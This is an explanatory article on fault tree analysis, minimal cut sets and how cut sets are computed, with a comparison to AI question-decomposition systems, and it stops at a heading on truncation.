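# Fault trees, minimal cut sets and which component failures are fatal to a system

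## Component failures, redundancy and questions split into parts

Whether a component failure stops the whole system or passes unnoticed depends mostly on how the parts are arranged. A fault tree diagrams that arrangement. It starts from one unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and traces it back through logical gates to the component failures that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event, and to rank components by how much each one matters. The method dates from the early 1960s and is common in aerospace and nuclear power. More recently, AI researchers have built systems with a similar structure, in which a model splits a question into smaller questions and combines the answers. In these systems too, only some mistakes ruin the final answer.

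*Fault Tree Analysis* (Rausand, 2005) uses a small fire-fighting system as an example. One engine drives two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone, and the water leaves through a single valve. Each of these four parts is a component, and a component fails when it stops doing its job. If pump 1 breaks down, pump 2 still delivers enough water. The extra pump is an example of redundancy, which means having more parts than the job strictly needs. The breakdown of pump 1 is a masked failure because redundancy stops its effect before it reaches the whole system. All the water has to pass through the valve, so a blockage there leaves the building without water even if everything else works. Engineers call this a single-point failure.

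The engine's failure is also a single-point failure, because both pumps depend on it and stop when it fails. This is easier to misjudge, since having two pumps looks like protection. If the owner bought a second engine so that each pump had its own, the failure of one engine would be masked, although neither engine would be any more reliable.

Once pump 1 has failed, nothing masks a failure of pump 2, which would now stop the water. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, says that one failure in a redundant system may not cause the unwanted event, but that safety stays degraded until somebody detects and corrects the failure.

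### Where fault trees come from

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree while studying the launch control system of Minuteman, a nuclear missile of the US Air Force. They wanted to know how likely the system was to launch a missile without an order. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces the idea to decision trees, which Bell combined with Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. This turned long chains of failing valves, pumps and power supplies into diagrams with a few standard symbols. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000) reports that H. Watson developed the method with A. Mearns in about 1961. Bell's report on launch safety is dated 15 September 1962. Bell also drew the failure paths of a household water heater as a simpler illustration.

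Boeing adopted the method almost at once. Its 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* required the analysts of a later Minuteman system to calculate the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches, identify the failures that contributed too much to them, and recommend corrections. Seven contractors each drew detailed trees for their own equipment, and an integrating contractor joined these into trees for the whole weapon system. According to Ericson, Boeing was using fault trees in designing commercial aircraft by about 1966.

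Nuclear power made fault trees famous and controversial. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a credible figure for the chance of a major reactor accident, but its attempts in the 1960s had failed to produce one. As Wellock recounts, one contractor put the rate at no more than one accident in 500 years of operation, while another method gave probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. In 1972 the commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed to build an estimate from fault trees and data on components. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and 70 man-years of work, and appeared under the name of the newly founded Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

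Critics attacked the study fiercely. According to the NRC's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, an outside review committee praised the study's methodology but called some of its calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the executive summary. The accident at the Three Mile Island power plant happened two months later, in 1979. The study had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Its account of how a reactor could fail had held up better than its figures for how often. The same can happen with any fault tree, since an analyst can get the logic right and still have poor data to put into it.

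*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) provided a textbook for the revival of fault tree analysis. It put into print material that the NRC had been teaching to its staff and contractors since 1975. One of the teachers, David Haasl, had recognized the method's value at Boeing in 1963.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes a calculation, made early in the Apollo project, of the probability of taking astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely. The result was so low that NASA avoided such calculations for two decades. It relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis, which examines the effects of each component failure separately, and began to use fault trees again after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Examining failures one at a time can miss pairs that are disastrous together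 when neither failure is serious alone. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider such combinations of likely and nearly harmless events often more dangerous than the rare single catastrophe.

### Questions split into sub-questions

Reasoning can have components too. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) shows how a language model can work in parts, using the question of whether Scooby Doo, the cartoon dog, would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The first subquestion is what type of animal Scooby Doo is, and the model's answer is a Great Dane. The next two are the size of an average Great Dane (32 to 36 inches tall) and of an average kangaroo pouch (about 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide). Given these sizes, Scooby Doo would not fit.

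A decomposition tree is a diagram of this process. The original question is at the top, its sub-questions are below it, and a difficult sub-question may have sub-questions of its own. In the splitting step, the model chooses the sub-questions. It answers each one, and in the combining step it merges these sub-answers into the root answer, which is the final answer to the original question. Sub-questions sometimes depend on earlier answers. For example, the model could not have asked about Great Danes before it knew what Scooby Doo was. In a stricter version, called factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a separate context that contains only the text needed for that sub-question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* explains that this keeps misleading material in the original question from influencing the sub-answers.

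The idea entered AI research around 2018 as a proposal about oversight. The research organisation Ought called it factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which somebody has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand tasks to 100 equally capable assistants. The assistants also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that their replies arrive immediately. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants too, which adds another 10,000 people, none of whom needs to understand the whole problem. Ought wanted to find out which problems such an organisation could and could not solve.

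Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the scheme into iterated amplification, a way of training models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A human expert splits a question into sub-questions, copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. This improves the copies, so they can answer harder questions in the next round. One of the paper's examples is the choice between two designs for a public transit system. The question splits into usefulness, total cost and possible risks. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs, and estimating construction costs leads to a search for comparable projects.

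Their experiments were much simpler than that. They used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program split up the tasks in place of a human. The model learned all five, but the researchers acknowledged that this did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The results are directly relevant to component failures because, during training, accuracy was slightly lower at each further level of the tree. This happened because a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers at the level below.

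By 2026, commercial AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, commonly split up tasks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that analyses a user's query and gives parts of it to subagents, which search at the same time. The lead agent merges their findings and decides whether to create more subagents. It therefore often chooses the parts during the work, and two runs on the same query can follow different steps.

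Splitting a question badly can spoil the result even if no subagent makes a factual mistake. When an early version of the lead agent gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

Splitting a task is not always worthwhile, either. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) compared single agents with agents that delegate to parallel subagents, as Codex and Claude Code allow. Each task was to build a whole program from a specification. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the program's pass rate on hidden tests by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. With one model, though, a single agent achieved most of that gain when given a one-sentence instruction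 to try out the reference program first. Some of the benefit of using many agents seems to come from more checking.

### Fatal, recoverable and inconsequential errors

A fatal error makes the root answer wrong. A recoverable error would do the same, but a later step corrects it. An inconsequential error leaves the root answer right even though nothing corrects it.

The Scooby Doo question can show fatal, recoverable and inconsequential errors. Suppose the model misidentifies Scooby Doo as a mouse. A mouse fits in a pouch, so the root answer is wrong and the error is fatal. If a later step corrects the animal to a dog and repeats the size question, the same mistake is recoverable. Now suppose the model identifies the animal correctly but wrongly gives the height of a Great Dane as 28 inches. This error is inconsequential because a 28-inch dog does not fit in a 12-inch pouch either. The large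 difference in size between dog and pouch makes the error harmless without any redundancy. Inconsequential errors are therefore a broader class than the masked failures of engineering, which are harmless because of redundancy.

Machines also have recoverable errors. In an example from Boeing's guide, a safety monitor detects a component's failure and prevents the resulting disaster, unless the monitor has already failed. Whether an error is recoverable thus depends on the state of something else, and a list of bad components would not show this dependence.

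The network task of Christiano and colleagues contains a small check of this sort. To find the first stop on the shortest path between two points, the program gets two candidates and tests whether each is next to the starting point. If only one passes, the program keeps it, so the impossible candidate does no harm. The check catches only some errors, because a neighbouring point in the wrong direction would also pass. Elsewhere in the task, a failed test yields a question mark instead of an answer, so the program detects the error but does not recover from it.

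### Two running examples

*Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey by Ruijters and Stoelinga, explains the method with a small computer that has spares for some of its parts. The unwanted event is the computer's failure.

| Label | Component | What the computer needs |
|---|---|---|
| B | Bus, the connection that carries data between parts | The bus |
| PS | Power supply, which serves both processors | The power supply |
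| C1, C2 | Two processors (CPUs) | Either one |
| M1, M2, M3 | Three memory units, which both processors use | Any two |

The other example is the question of which of two towns, X or Y, grew faster in the past decade, measured by percentage change in population. An AI model answers it in four steps.

1. The splitting step turns the question into two sub-questions, one about the growth of X and one about the growth of Y.
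2. The model answers the sub-question about X three times, starting afresh each time. A majority vote then adopts the figure that at least two of the three answers share.
3. The model answers the sub-question about Y once.
4. The combining step compares the two figures and names the town with the higher one.

The split, like the computer's wiring, stays the same throughout the run. The unwanted event is a root answer that names the wrong town.

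## How a fault tree is built

An analyst builds a fault tree from the top down, starting with the unwanted event. This top event determines what else belongs in the tree. On a crewed launch, for example, the top event might be the loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission. Stamatelatos and colleagues expect these to lead to different trees, even for the same mission. The analysts of the Minuteman missile needed only three trees, one of which dealt with the accidental ignition of a motor.

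The top event has to be precise, which is easiest if the analyst first writes down what counts as success. Suppose a cooling system succeeds if two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours. It then fails if at least two pumps do not start or do not run for the full 12 hours. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts define the wrong top event surprisingly often, because they do not check it with the person who will use the results to make a decision.

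The analyst then sets the boundary of the analysis. This covers the design version, each component's initial state, and outside supplies such as electricity and water. If the tree leaves out the electricity supply, the analyst has to state whether the power is on.

The level of detail also needs a limit. A valve has over a hundred parts, but data on their failures hardly exist, and a list of broken parts would make it hard to see that the valve was the problem. Most trees therefore stop at valves, pumps and identifiable human errors, which become the basic events. The trees still have to go deep enough to show what components share, such as the single engine that drives both pumps in the fire-fighting system.

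### Immediate causes

For each event, the analyst looks for the immediate causes that are necessary and sufficient, meaning that together they always produce the event and it never happens without them.

Suppose no water comes out of a faucet. The immediate cause is that either the faucet is blocked or no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, the analyst looks at the pipe that feeds the faucet, then at the next valve upstream, and so on, before considering whether the water company turned off the supply. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this the "think small" rule.

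An analyst who takes larger steps can miss causes. In another of their examples, device D sends a signal to device E after receiving a signal from B, C or both. The top event is that E gets no signal. An analyst who immediately writes "no input to D" has overlooked the possibility that D received a signal and failed to pass it on. The immediate cause is "no output from D", which can occur because D has failed or because it has received no input. D receives no input only if neither B nor C sends a signal.

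### Gates

A gate connects an event to its immediate causes, which are the gate's inputs. Four kinds are enough for most trees.

| Gate | The output event occurs if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OR | At least one input occurs | A valve is closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test |
| AND | All inputs occur | An electrical circuit loses power because two fuel cells and a battery have all failed |
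| k-out-of-n, or voting | At least k of the n inputs occur | A safety system misses a hazard because two of its three sensors have failed |
| INHIBIT | The input occurs while a stated condition holds | A chemical reaction runs to completion if the reagents are present and there is a catalyst |

An OR gate is a 1-out-of-n gate, and an AND gate is an n-out-of-n gate. An INHIBIT gate has the same logic as a two-input AND gate, but its symbol shows that one input is a condition. Other gates represent failures that matter only in a certain order.

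Voting gates are easy to get wrong because engineers usually describe how many parts must work, whereas a fault tree counts how many have failed. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of four sensors, two of which must work. The system survives two failures but fails at the third, so the tree needs a 3-out-of-4 gate. In general, if k of n parts must work, the system fails when n − k + 1 have failed. If two of three parts must work, both numbers are two.

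A fault tree describes how a system fails, so AND and OR are swapped compared with a description of how it works. If water has to pass through a pump and a valve, the failure of either one stops the flow, so the tree needs an OR gate. If either of two pumps is enough, the flow stops only if both fail, so the tree needs an AND gate.

### Failures and faults

All failures are faults, but a fault can also occur in a component that is working as designed. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a bridge that opens to let ships through. If the operator gives the command at the wrong time, the bridge opens as designed and has not failed, but its opening at that moment is a fault. The description of a fault therefore has to state what happens and when, and in this example the system being analysed has to include the operator.

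Component faults fall into three groups. A primary fault is a component's failure under conditions it was designed for, as when a tank with a defective weld bursts at a pressure it should have withstood. A secondary fault is a failure under conditions beyond those it was designed for, as when the tank bursts because the pressure rises above its limit. In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or place, usually because of a wrong signal from upstream. Stamatelatos and colleagues also count it as a command fault when a component does nothing because it has lost its signal or control power.

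If a fault belongs to a single component, the analyst puts an OR gate under it and uses these three groups as a checklist of possible causes. A fault that involves several components may need any kind of gate. In a circuit with a battery, a switch and a motor, if the motor has power but does not start, that is a component fault. If the motor starts unexpectedly, the analyst has to look beyond it to find out why it received power.

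Another rule is to assume "no miracles". If a fault would spread when another component works normally, the analyst assumes that component works normally rather than counting on a lucky failure to stop the fault. Andrews and Lunt recommend such guidelines but note that no set of rules can guarantee the right logic.

### The computer's tree

Ruijters and Stoelinga count a failure of their computer only while it is in use, because repairs can take place during scheduled downtime. The tree therefore starts with an INHIBIT gate, G1, whose condition U is that the computer is in use.

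Below it, an OR gate has two inputs: the bus fails, or neither processor can compute. Since one processor is enough, the second input needs an AND gate. Processor 1 cannot compute if it breaks down, has no power or has too little memory, so it needs another OR gate. The same is true of processor 2. Memory is too small when two of the three units have failed.

```
Computer fails while in use                 G1: INHIBIT, condition U
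└─ Computer cannot run                      G2: OR
   ├─ B
   └─ Neither processor can compute         G3: AND
      ├─ Processor 1 cannot compute         G4: OR
      │  ├─ C1
      │  ├─ PS
      │  └─ Too little memory               G6: 2-out-of-3
      │     └─ M1, M2, M3
      └─ Processor 2 cannot compute         G5: OR
         ├─ C2
         ├─ PS
         └─ Too little memory               G6, as above
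```

PS appears twice because both processors need power, but the computer has only one power supply. PS is therefore a repeated event, a single basic event that enters the tree in more than one place. Its failure produces both inputs of the AND gate at once, so reading the two entries as separate power supplies would wrongly suggest that both had to fail. The whole memory branch is repeated too. If the analyst draws PS and G6 only once, with lines to both G4 and G5, the diagram is no longer strictly a tree, because some branches meet again further down. It is then a directed acyclic graph.

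Repeated events can be harder to spot in a real safety system. Andrews and Lunt analyse one that responds to gas leaks by closing two valves and opening a third. All three move when they lose power. A computer cuts the power through a relay as soon as either of two sensors detects gas. As a backup, an alarm alerts an operator, who can cut the power with a push button. The alarm also depends on the computer, so the two ways of cutting the power are not independent. If the computer fails, the relay stays closed and the alarm doesn't alert the operator.

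### The structure function

The structure function turns the tree into a formula. Each component gets the value 1 if it has failed and 0 if it works. The function φ is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the function for the computer while it is in use is

φ = B ∨ [(C1 ∨ PS ∨ G6) ∧ (C2 ∨ PS ∨ G6)],

where G6 is 1 if M1 + M2 + M3 is at least 2.

Suppose C1 and M2 have failed. Only one memory unit is down, so G6 is 0. The first round bracket is 1 because of C1, but the second is 0, so φ is 0 and the computer keeps running. If M3 also fails, G6 and the second bracket become 1, and the computer stops. If only PS has failed, both brackets are 1 and the computer also stops.

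Each of the seven components is either working or failed, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible states. The computer runs in only 12 of them. The bus and the power supply must both work, the processors have three acceptable states (both working, or either one failed), and the memory has four (all working, or any one failed).

Once the computer has failed, a further component failure cannot bring it back. Such a system is called coherent, meaning that if a set of failures makes it fail, so does every larger set that contains it. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that every standard fault tree is coherent. This is because an extra input can switch on an AND, OR or voting gate but never switch it off.

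A NOT gate, whose output occurs when its input does not, can make a tree non-coherent. For example, a valve that is stuck open might spill fuel only while a pump is feeding it. An analyst could write the spill as "the valve is stuck AND the pump has NOT failed". In this tree, the stuck valve causes a spill, and the failure of the pump ends it. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, a non-coherent tree often contains a modelling error. The no-miracles rule avoids the problem here because the analyst assumes that the pump works and keeps only the stuck valve as a cause.

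An exclusive OR gate, whose output occurs if exactly one of its two inputs occurs, is not coherent either. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that replacing it with an ordinary OR gate usually changes the numbers very little.

### Success trees

Every fault tree has a dual, the success tree, which shows how to avoid the top event. To build it, the analyst replaces each failure with its opposite and swaps AND and OR gates. A gate that requires at least k of n parts to fail becomes a gate that requires at least n − k + 1 of them to work. In the success tree, the computer works while in use if the bus works and at least one processor can compute. Processor 1 can compute if C1, the power supply and at least two memory units work.

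The two trees contain the same information, but failure is usually easier to work with. People may disagree about whether a new aircraft is a success if it flies fast but carries less than planned, but hardly anyone would dispute that a crash is a failure. The calculations for failure are often shorter too. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare the two calculations for two parallel valves that operate in two phases. In each phase, at least one valve must open, and both must be closed at the end. Each valve has a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴ of not opening and 2 × 10⁻⁴ of not closing in each phase.

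If one valve does not open, the other can do the job, so the only single failures that matter are failures to close. Two valves and two phases give four such failures, each with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 8 × 10⁻⁴. This leaves out double failures, which are much rarer. Adding up the probabilities of success gives about the same result. The system succeeds if everything works (0.99880027), if one valve fails to open in the first phase (0.00019988), or if one fails to open in the second (0.00019982). These sum to 0.99919997, so the failure probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁴.

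### Working forward from components

Failure modes and effects analysis goes in the opposite direction, from the failures of single components to their effects on the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues apply it to two parallel amplifiers, each with a failure probability of 1 × 10⁻³. In 90% of failures, the amplifier goes open-circuit, which does no harm as long as the other one works. Another 5% are short circuits, which always bring down the system. The remaining 5% are other kinds of failure, which the analysts treat as fatal as a precaution. The estimated probability that a single failure stops the system is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁴. Adding up all component failures would have given 2 × 10⁻³.

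A forward analysis of the computer would identify the bus and the power supply as critical and the loss of either processor alone as harmless, but it would miss that losing both processors is fatal. Analysts can extend the method to pairs of failures, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to examine by hand.

Analysts also cannot build a fault tree by joining the results of forward analyses. Stamatelatos and colleagues argue that these analyses start from a chosen list of failures that may be incomplete, and do not show how the failures combine. They still recommend using forward analysis to check a finished tree, because it may reveal a cause that the tree lacks.

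### What a fault tree leaves out

A fault tree contains only the causes that the analyst thought of and considered realistic, and no calculation on the finished tree can reveal a missing one. Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, propose using a language model to suggest further causes while a human analyst stays in charge, with a car's lane-keeping system as their test case. Such suggestions can make a tree more complete but cannot show that no cause is missing.

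A tree also describes one configuration at one time. If engineers take a pump out for maintenance, a tree that treats it as an available spare is wrong until somebody changes it. Andrews and Lunt describe a partial remedy called a house event, which the analyst sets to true or false to switch whole branches on or off. One tree can then cover several operating modes if the analyst knows them in advance.

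Language models can now draft entire fault trees. Early attempts were unreliable. Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, typically expected to make 5 to 10 attempts at correcting a draft. When told that both of an aircraft's air-conditioning packs had to work, GPT-4 wrongly concluded that the air supply would be lost only if both failed. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model*, got much better results for a reactor's auxiliary feedwater system. In all 20 runs, the model's tree had the same top-event probability as an expert's, 1.450 × 10⁻⁵, and the same number of minimal cut sets, 6,184. The researchers had supplied the list of failure modes, so the runs did not test whether the model could identify missing causes. Two trees can also have the same number of cut sets without having the same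 sets. Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, propose a stricter check, which measures what share of the draft's cut sets appear in the expert's tree and what share of the expert's appear in the draft. They compare cut sets because two correct trees can look quite different on paper. They have not yet applied the check to real case studies.

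## Minimal cut sets: the smallest combinations of failures that are fatal

Two correct fault trees for the same system have the same minimal cut sets even if their gates are arranged differently, because the sets depend only on which combinations of failures make the system fail.

A cut set is a set of basic events that cause the top event whenever they all occur. In terms of the structure function, a set C is a cut set if φ = 1 when every component in C has failed and all the others work. A cut set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a cut set, so removing any one event would leave the system running. The order of a cut set is the number of basic events in it, and a minimal cut set of order one is a single-point failure.

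In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example computer, the failure of all three memory units is a cut set but not a minimal one, since two failed units are enough to make the computer fail. Of the computer's 128 possible states, 116 are failures, and each corresponds to a cut set, but only six of these cut sets are minimal. Because the computer is coherent, a combination of failures is fatal exactly when it contains at least one of these six.

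Strictly speaking, the condition U, that the computer is in use, belongs to every set, and Ruijters and Stoelinga write {U, B} for a failure of the bus. U is not a component failure, so it is simpler to leave it out and consider the computer only while it is in use.

### Deriving the computer's sets

To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes an equation for each gate and then works down from the top, replacing each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain. The computer has these equations:

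```
G2 = B ∨ G3
G3 = G4 ∧ G5
G4 = C1 ∨ PS ∨ G6
G5 = C2 ∨ PS ∨ G6
G6 = (M1 ∧ M2) ∨ (M1 ∧ M3) ∨ (M2 ∧ M3)
```

The last equation spells out the 2-out-of-3 gate as three pairs of memory units. Starting from G2, the substitutions are

φ = B ∨ G3

φ = B ∨ (G4 ∧ G5)

φ = B ∨ [(C1 ∨ PS ∨ G6) ∧ (C2 ∨ PS ∨ G6)].

Multiplying out the square bracket pairs each of the three events from G4 with each of the three from G5, which gives nine combinations. Two laws of Boolean algebra simplify them. Under the idempotent law, X ∧ X = X, requiring the same failure twice is the same as requiring it once. Under the law of absorption, X ∨ (X ∧ Y) = X, there is no need to list X together with Y if X is enough by itself.

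| From G4 | With C2 | With PS | With G6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | C1 ∧ C2 stays | PS absorbs C1 ∧ PS | G6 absorbs C1 ∧ G6 |
| PS | PS absorbs PS ∧ C2 | PS ∧ PS = PS | PS absorbs PS ∧ G6 |
| G6 | G6 absorbs G6 ∧ C2 | PS absorbs G6 ∧ PS | G6 ∧ G6 = G6 |

Only C1 ∧ C2, PS and G6 are left. Replacing G6 with its three pairs gives

φ = B ∨ PS ∨ (C1 ∧ C2) ∨ (M1 ∧ M2) ∨ (M1 ∧ M3) ∨ (M2 ∧ M3).

Each term is a minimal cut set. Two of them, {B} and {PS}, have order one. The other four have order two: {C1, C2}, {M1, M2}, {M1, M3} and {M2, M3}.

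The bus is easy to spot in the diagram as a single-point failure because it feeds directly into an OR gate near the top. The power supply is also a single-point failure, but it is easier to miss because it sits below the AND gate G3. In the table, combining its two entries gives PS ∧ PS, which simplifies to PS.

Vesely and colleagues advise engineers to design systems so that AND gates are as close to the top of the tree as possible, to eliminate single-point failures. They note that the family car does not follow this principle, since many single failures can immobilise it. Even with an AND gate at the very top, a single failure can still be fatal. One of their practice trees has such a gate, with the inputs A ∨ B ∨ C and C ∨ (A ∧ B). The tree simplifies to C ∨ (A ∧ B), so C is fatal by itself. The same formula describes a reactor's water supply in which A and B are failures of two pumps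 and C is the failure of a valve.

### Using the list

A design rule may require that no single component failure can stop the system. An analyst can check this by looking for minimal cut sets of order one. The minimal cut sets also help to check the tree itself. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend taking the smallest sets and confirming on a system diagram that each would cause the top event.

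Vesely and colleagues show how cut sets can lead to a better design. In their example, a pump fills a tank in 60 seconds. A pressure switch then opens, which makes a relay cut the power to the pump. If the pressure switch fails, a timer is meant to shut everything down before continued pumping bursts the tank.

This tree has five minimal cut sets. Two are single-point failures: a defect in the tank and a relay stuck closed. The other three each combine a failed pressure switch with the failure of another part of the control circuit. The relay is the more worrying single-point failure because it is an active part and the timer cannot stop the pump if the relay is stuck. Using two relays would help, but Vesely and colleagues think the design has a deeper fault because the safety device monitors the controls instead of the pressure. They would remove the timer and put a relief valve on the tank.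 They also report that students drawing this tree often go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and so miss the relay.

### How computers find minimal cut sets

Large trees need software. PREP, released in 1970, was the first program to find cut sets. One of its methods was to try every single failure, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. The computer example has 7 single failures and 21 pairs, so 28 trials are enough to find all six sets. With 2,000 components, the most PREP accepted, there are about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three.

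MOCUS replaced PREP's search in 1972 by automating top-down substitution. It keeps a table in which each row is a combination of events and gates. It replaces an AND gate by putting all the gate's inputs in the same row, and an OR gate by making a separate row for each input.

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, uses the example of a safety system with two methods of detecting a hazard. One uses sensors S1 and S2 and a logic unit L1, and fails if any of these fails. The other uses sensor S3 and relay R1, and fails if either does. The system fails if both detection methods fail, or if both of its valves, V1 and V2, fail.

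| Step | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| Replace the top OR gate | G2; G3 |
| Replace the AND gates G2 and G3 | G4, G5; V1, V2 |
| Replace the OR gate G4 | S1, G5; S2, G5; L1, G5; V1, V2 |
| Replace the OR gate G5 | S1, S3; S2, S3; L1, S3; S1, R1; S2, R1; L1, R1; V1, V2 |

The tree has seven minimal cut sets of order two and no single-point failures. The rows here are already minimal because no basic event is repeated. In a tree with repeated events, MOCUS has to remove the rows that contain other rows. If the computer's gates were fully multiplied out before simplification, the table would have 26 rows, 20 of them unnecessary.

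Other programs work from the bottom up, starting with the gates that have only basic events as inputs and substituting the results into the gates above. This usually produces larger intermediate results, but it also gives the minimal cut sets of every gate. An analyst could see, for example, that five minimal cut sets disable processor 1: {C1}, {PS} and the three pairs of memory units.

One bottom-up program, ELRAFT, assigned each basic event its own prime number and represented a combination of events by the product of their primes. If A is 2 and C is 5, the set {A, C} is 10. This makes absorption easy, because one set contains another exactly when its number is divisible by the other's. But in large trees the products soon became too big for the computers of the time.

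### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents the structure function as a series of yes-or-no questions about components. To build one, the analyst chooses a component and works out what remains of the function if it has failed and if it works. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the general formula, known as the Shannon expansion:

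F(x₁, x₂, …) = [x₁ ∧ F(1, x₂, …)] ∨ [¬x₁ ∧ F(0, x₂, …)],

where ¬x₁ means that component 1 has not failed.

The reactor's water supply, for example, has the function C ∨ (A ∧ B). If pump A has failed, the function becomes C ∨ B, so the system fails if either the valve or pump B does. If pump A works, the system fails only if the valve does.

```
Has pump A failed?
├─ yes: Has pump B failed?
│       ├─ yes: system fails
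│       └─ no:  go to the question about valve C
└─ no:  Has valve C failed?
        ├─ yes: system fails
        └─ no:  system works
```

Two routes lead to the question about the valve, but the diagram includes it only once. Sharing questions in this way keeps the diagrams compact. This one has three questions, whereas a full tree of all possible answers would have seven.

To find cut sets, the program follows every route that ends in system failure and lists the failed components on it. The three routes here give {A, B}, {A, C} and {C}. The set {A, C} is not minimal because it contains {C}, so the program has to remove it or build the sets in a way that avoids non-minimal ones.

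According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, these diagrams are usually faster than rewriting Boolean formulas, although in the worst case their size grows exponentially. Their size also depends heavily on the order of the questions. In one of Ruijters and Stoelinga's examples, the same fault tree produces a diagram with 13 nodes in one order and 9 in another. Finding the best order is an NP-hard problem, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so programs use rules of thumb. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using the diagrams alongside cut sets. The diagrams give exact probabilities efficiently, while a list of minimal cut sets makes it easier to see which combinations are dangerous.

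### Searching for the likeliest sets

Some methods do not try to find every minimal cut set. PREP also offered a Monte Carlo search, which repeatedly picks components to fail at random, according to their failure probabilities. Any combination that causes the top event is a cut set, and further trials reduce it to a minimal one. The search takes little memory, but it may need a huge number of trials and can miss sets, especially unlikely ones.

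*Fault Tree Analysis: Identifying Maximum Probability Minimal Cut Sets with MaxSAT* (Barrère and Hankin, 2020) describes a more recent approach that searches directly for the most probable minimal cut set, and illustrates it with a fire protection system. The system fails if both of its sensors fail, if there is no water, if the nozzles are blocked, or if neither automatic nor remote triggering works. Remote triggering can fail because of a broken communications channel or a cyberattack.

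If failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. Barrère and Hankin replace each probability p with −log p, which turns the product into a sum and gives more likely events smaller penalties. They then use a MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values with the lowest total penalty, to find the most probable set of events that causes the top event.

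| Minimal cut set | Probability | Sum of −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors fail | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Automatic triggering and the channel fail | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 5.30 |
| Automatic triggering fails during a cyberattack | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 5.99 |
| Nozzles are blocked | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| No water | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The most likely minimal cut set is the failure of both sensors. It is ten times as probable as blocked nozzles, even though blocked nozzles are a single-point failure. Barrère and Hankin report that their tool can analyze fault trees with thousands of nodes in seconds.

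### Why analysts leave sets out

The number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Suppose an AND gate has ten inputs, each of which is an OR gate with ten basic events of its own. Each minimal cut set then contains one event from each OR gate, so the tree has 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, minimal cut sets from only 100 basic events and 11 gates. Voting gates can have a similar effect, and a single 10-out-of-20 gate produces 184,756 sets. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had over 64 million cut sets.

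No algorithm can avoid this growth if it has to list every set. Ruijters and Stoelinga doubt a published claim that one method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of basic events, because the list can be exponentially long. Some programs reduce the work by analysing independent parts of the tree separately, or by treating "any 10 of these 20" as a single term.

The most common solution is truncation, discarding sets above a certain order or below a certain probability. If each component has a failure probability of about 10⁻³ and failures are independent, a set of order one has a probability of about 10⁻³, a set of order two 10⁻⁶ and a set of order three 10⁻⁹. The *Reactor Safety Study* therefore used only sets of order one and two to calculate the effect of independent failures.

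Some analysts apply similar reasoning while they are still drawing the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a rule that an AND gate's inputs need not be developed further if there are four or more of them, or sometimes three, and smaller combinations are already known. The analyst must check that the inputs share no hardware, because a shared power supply would be a single-point failure, as it is in the computer.

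Truncation can go wrong in several ways:

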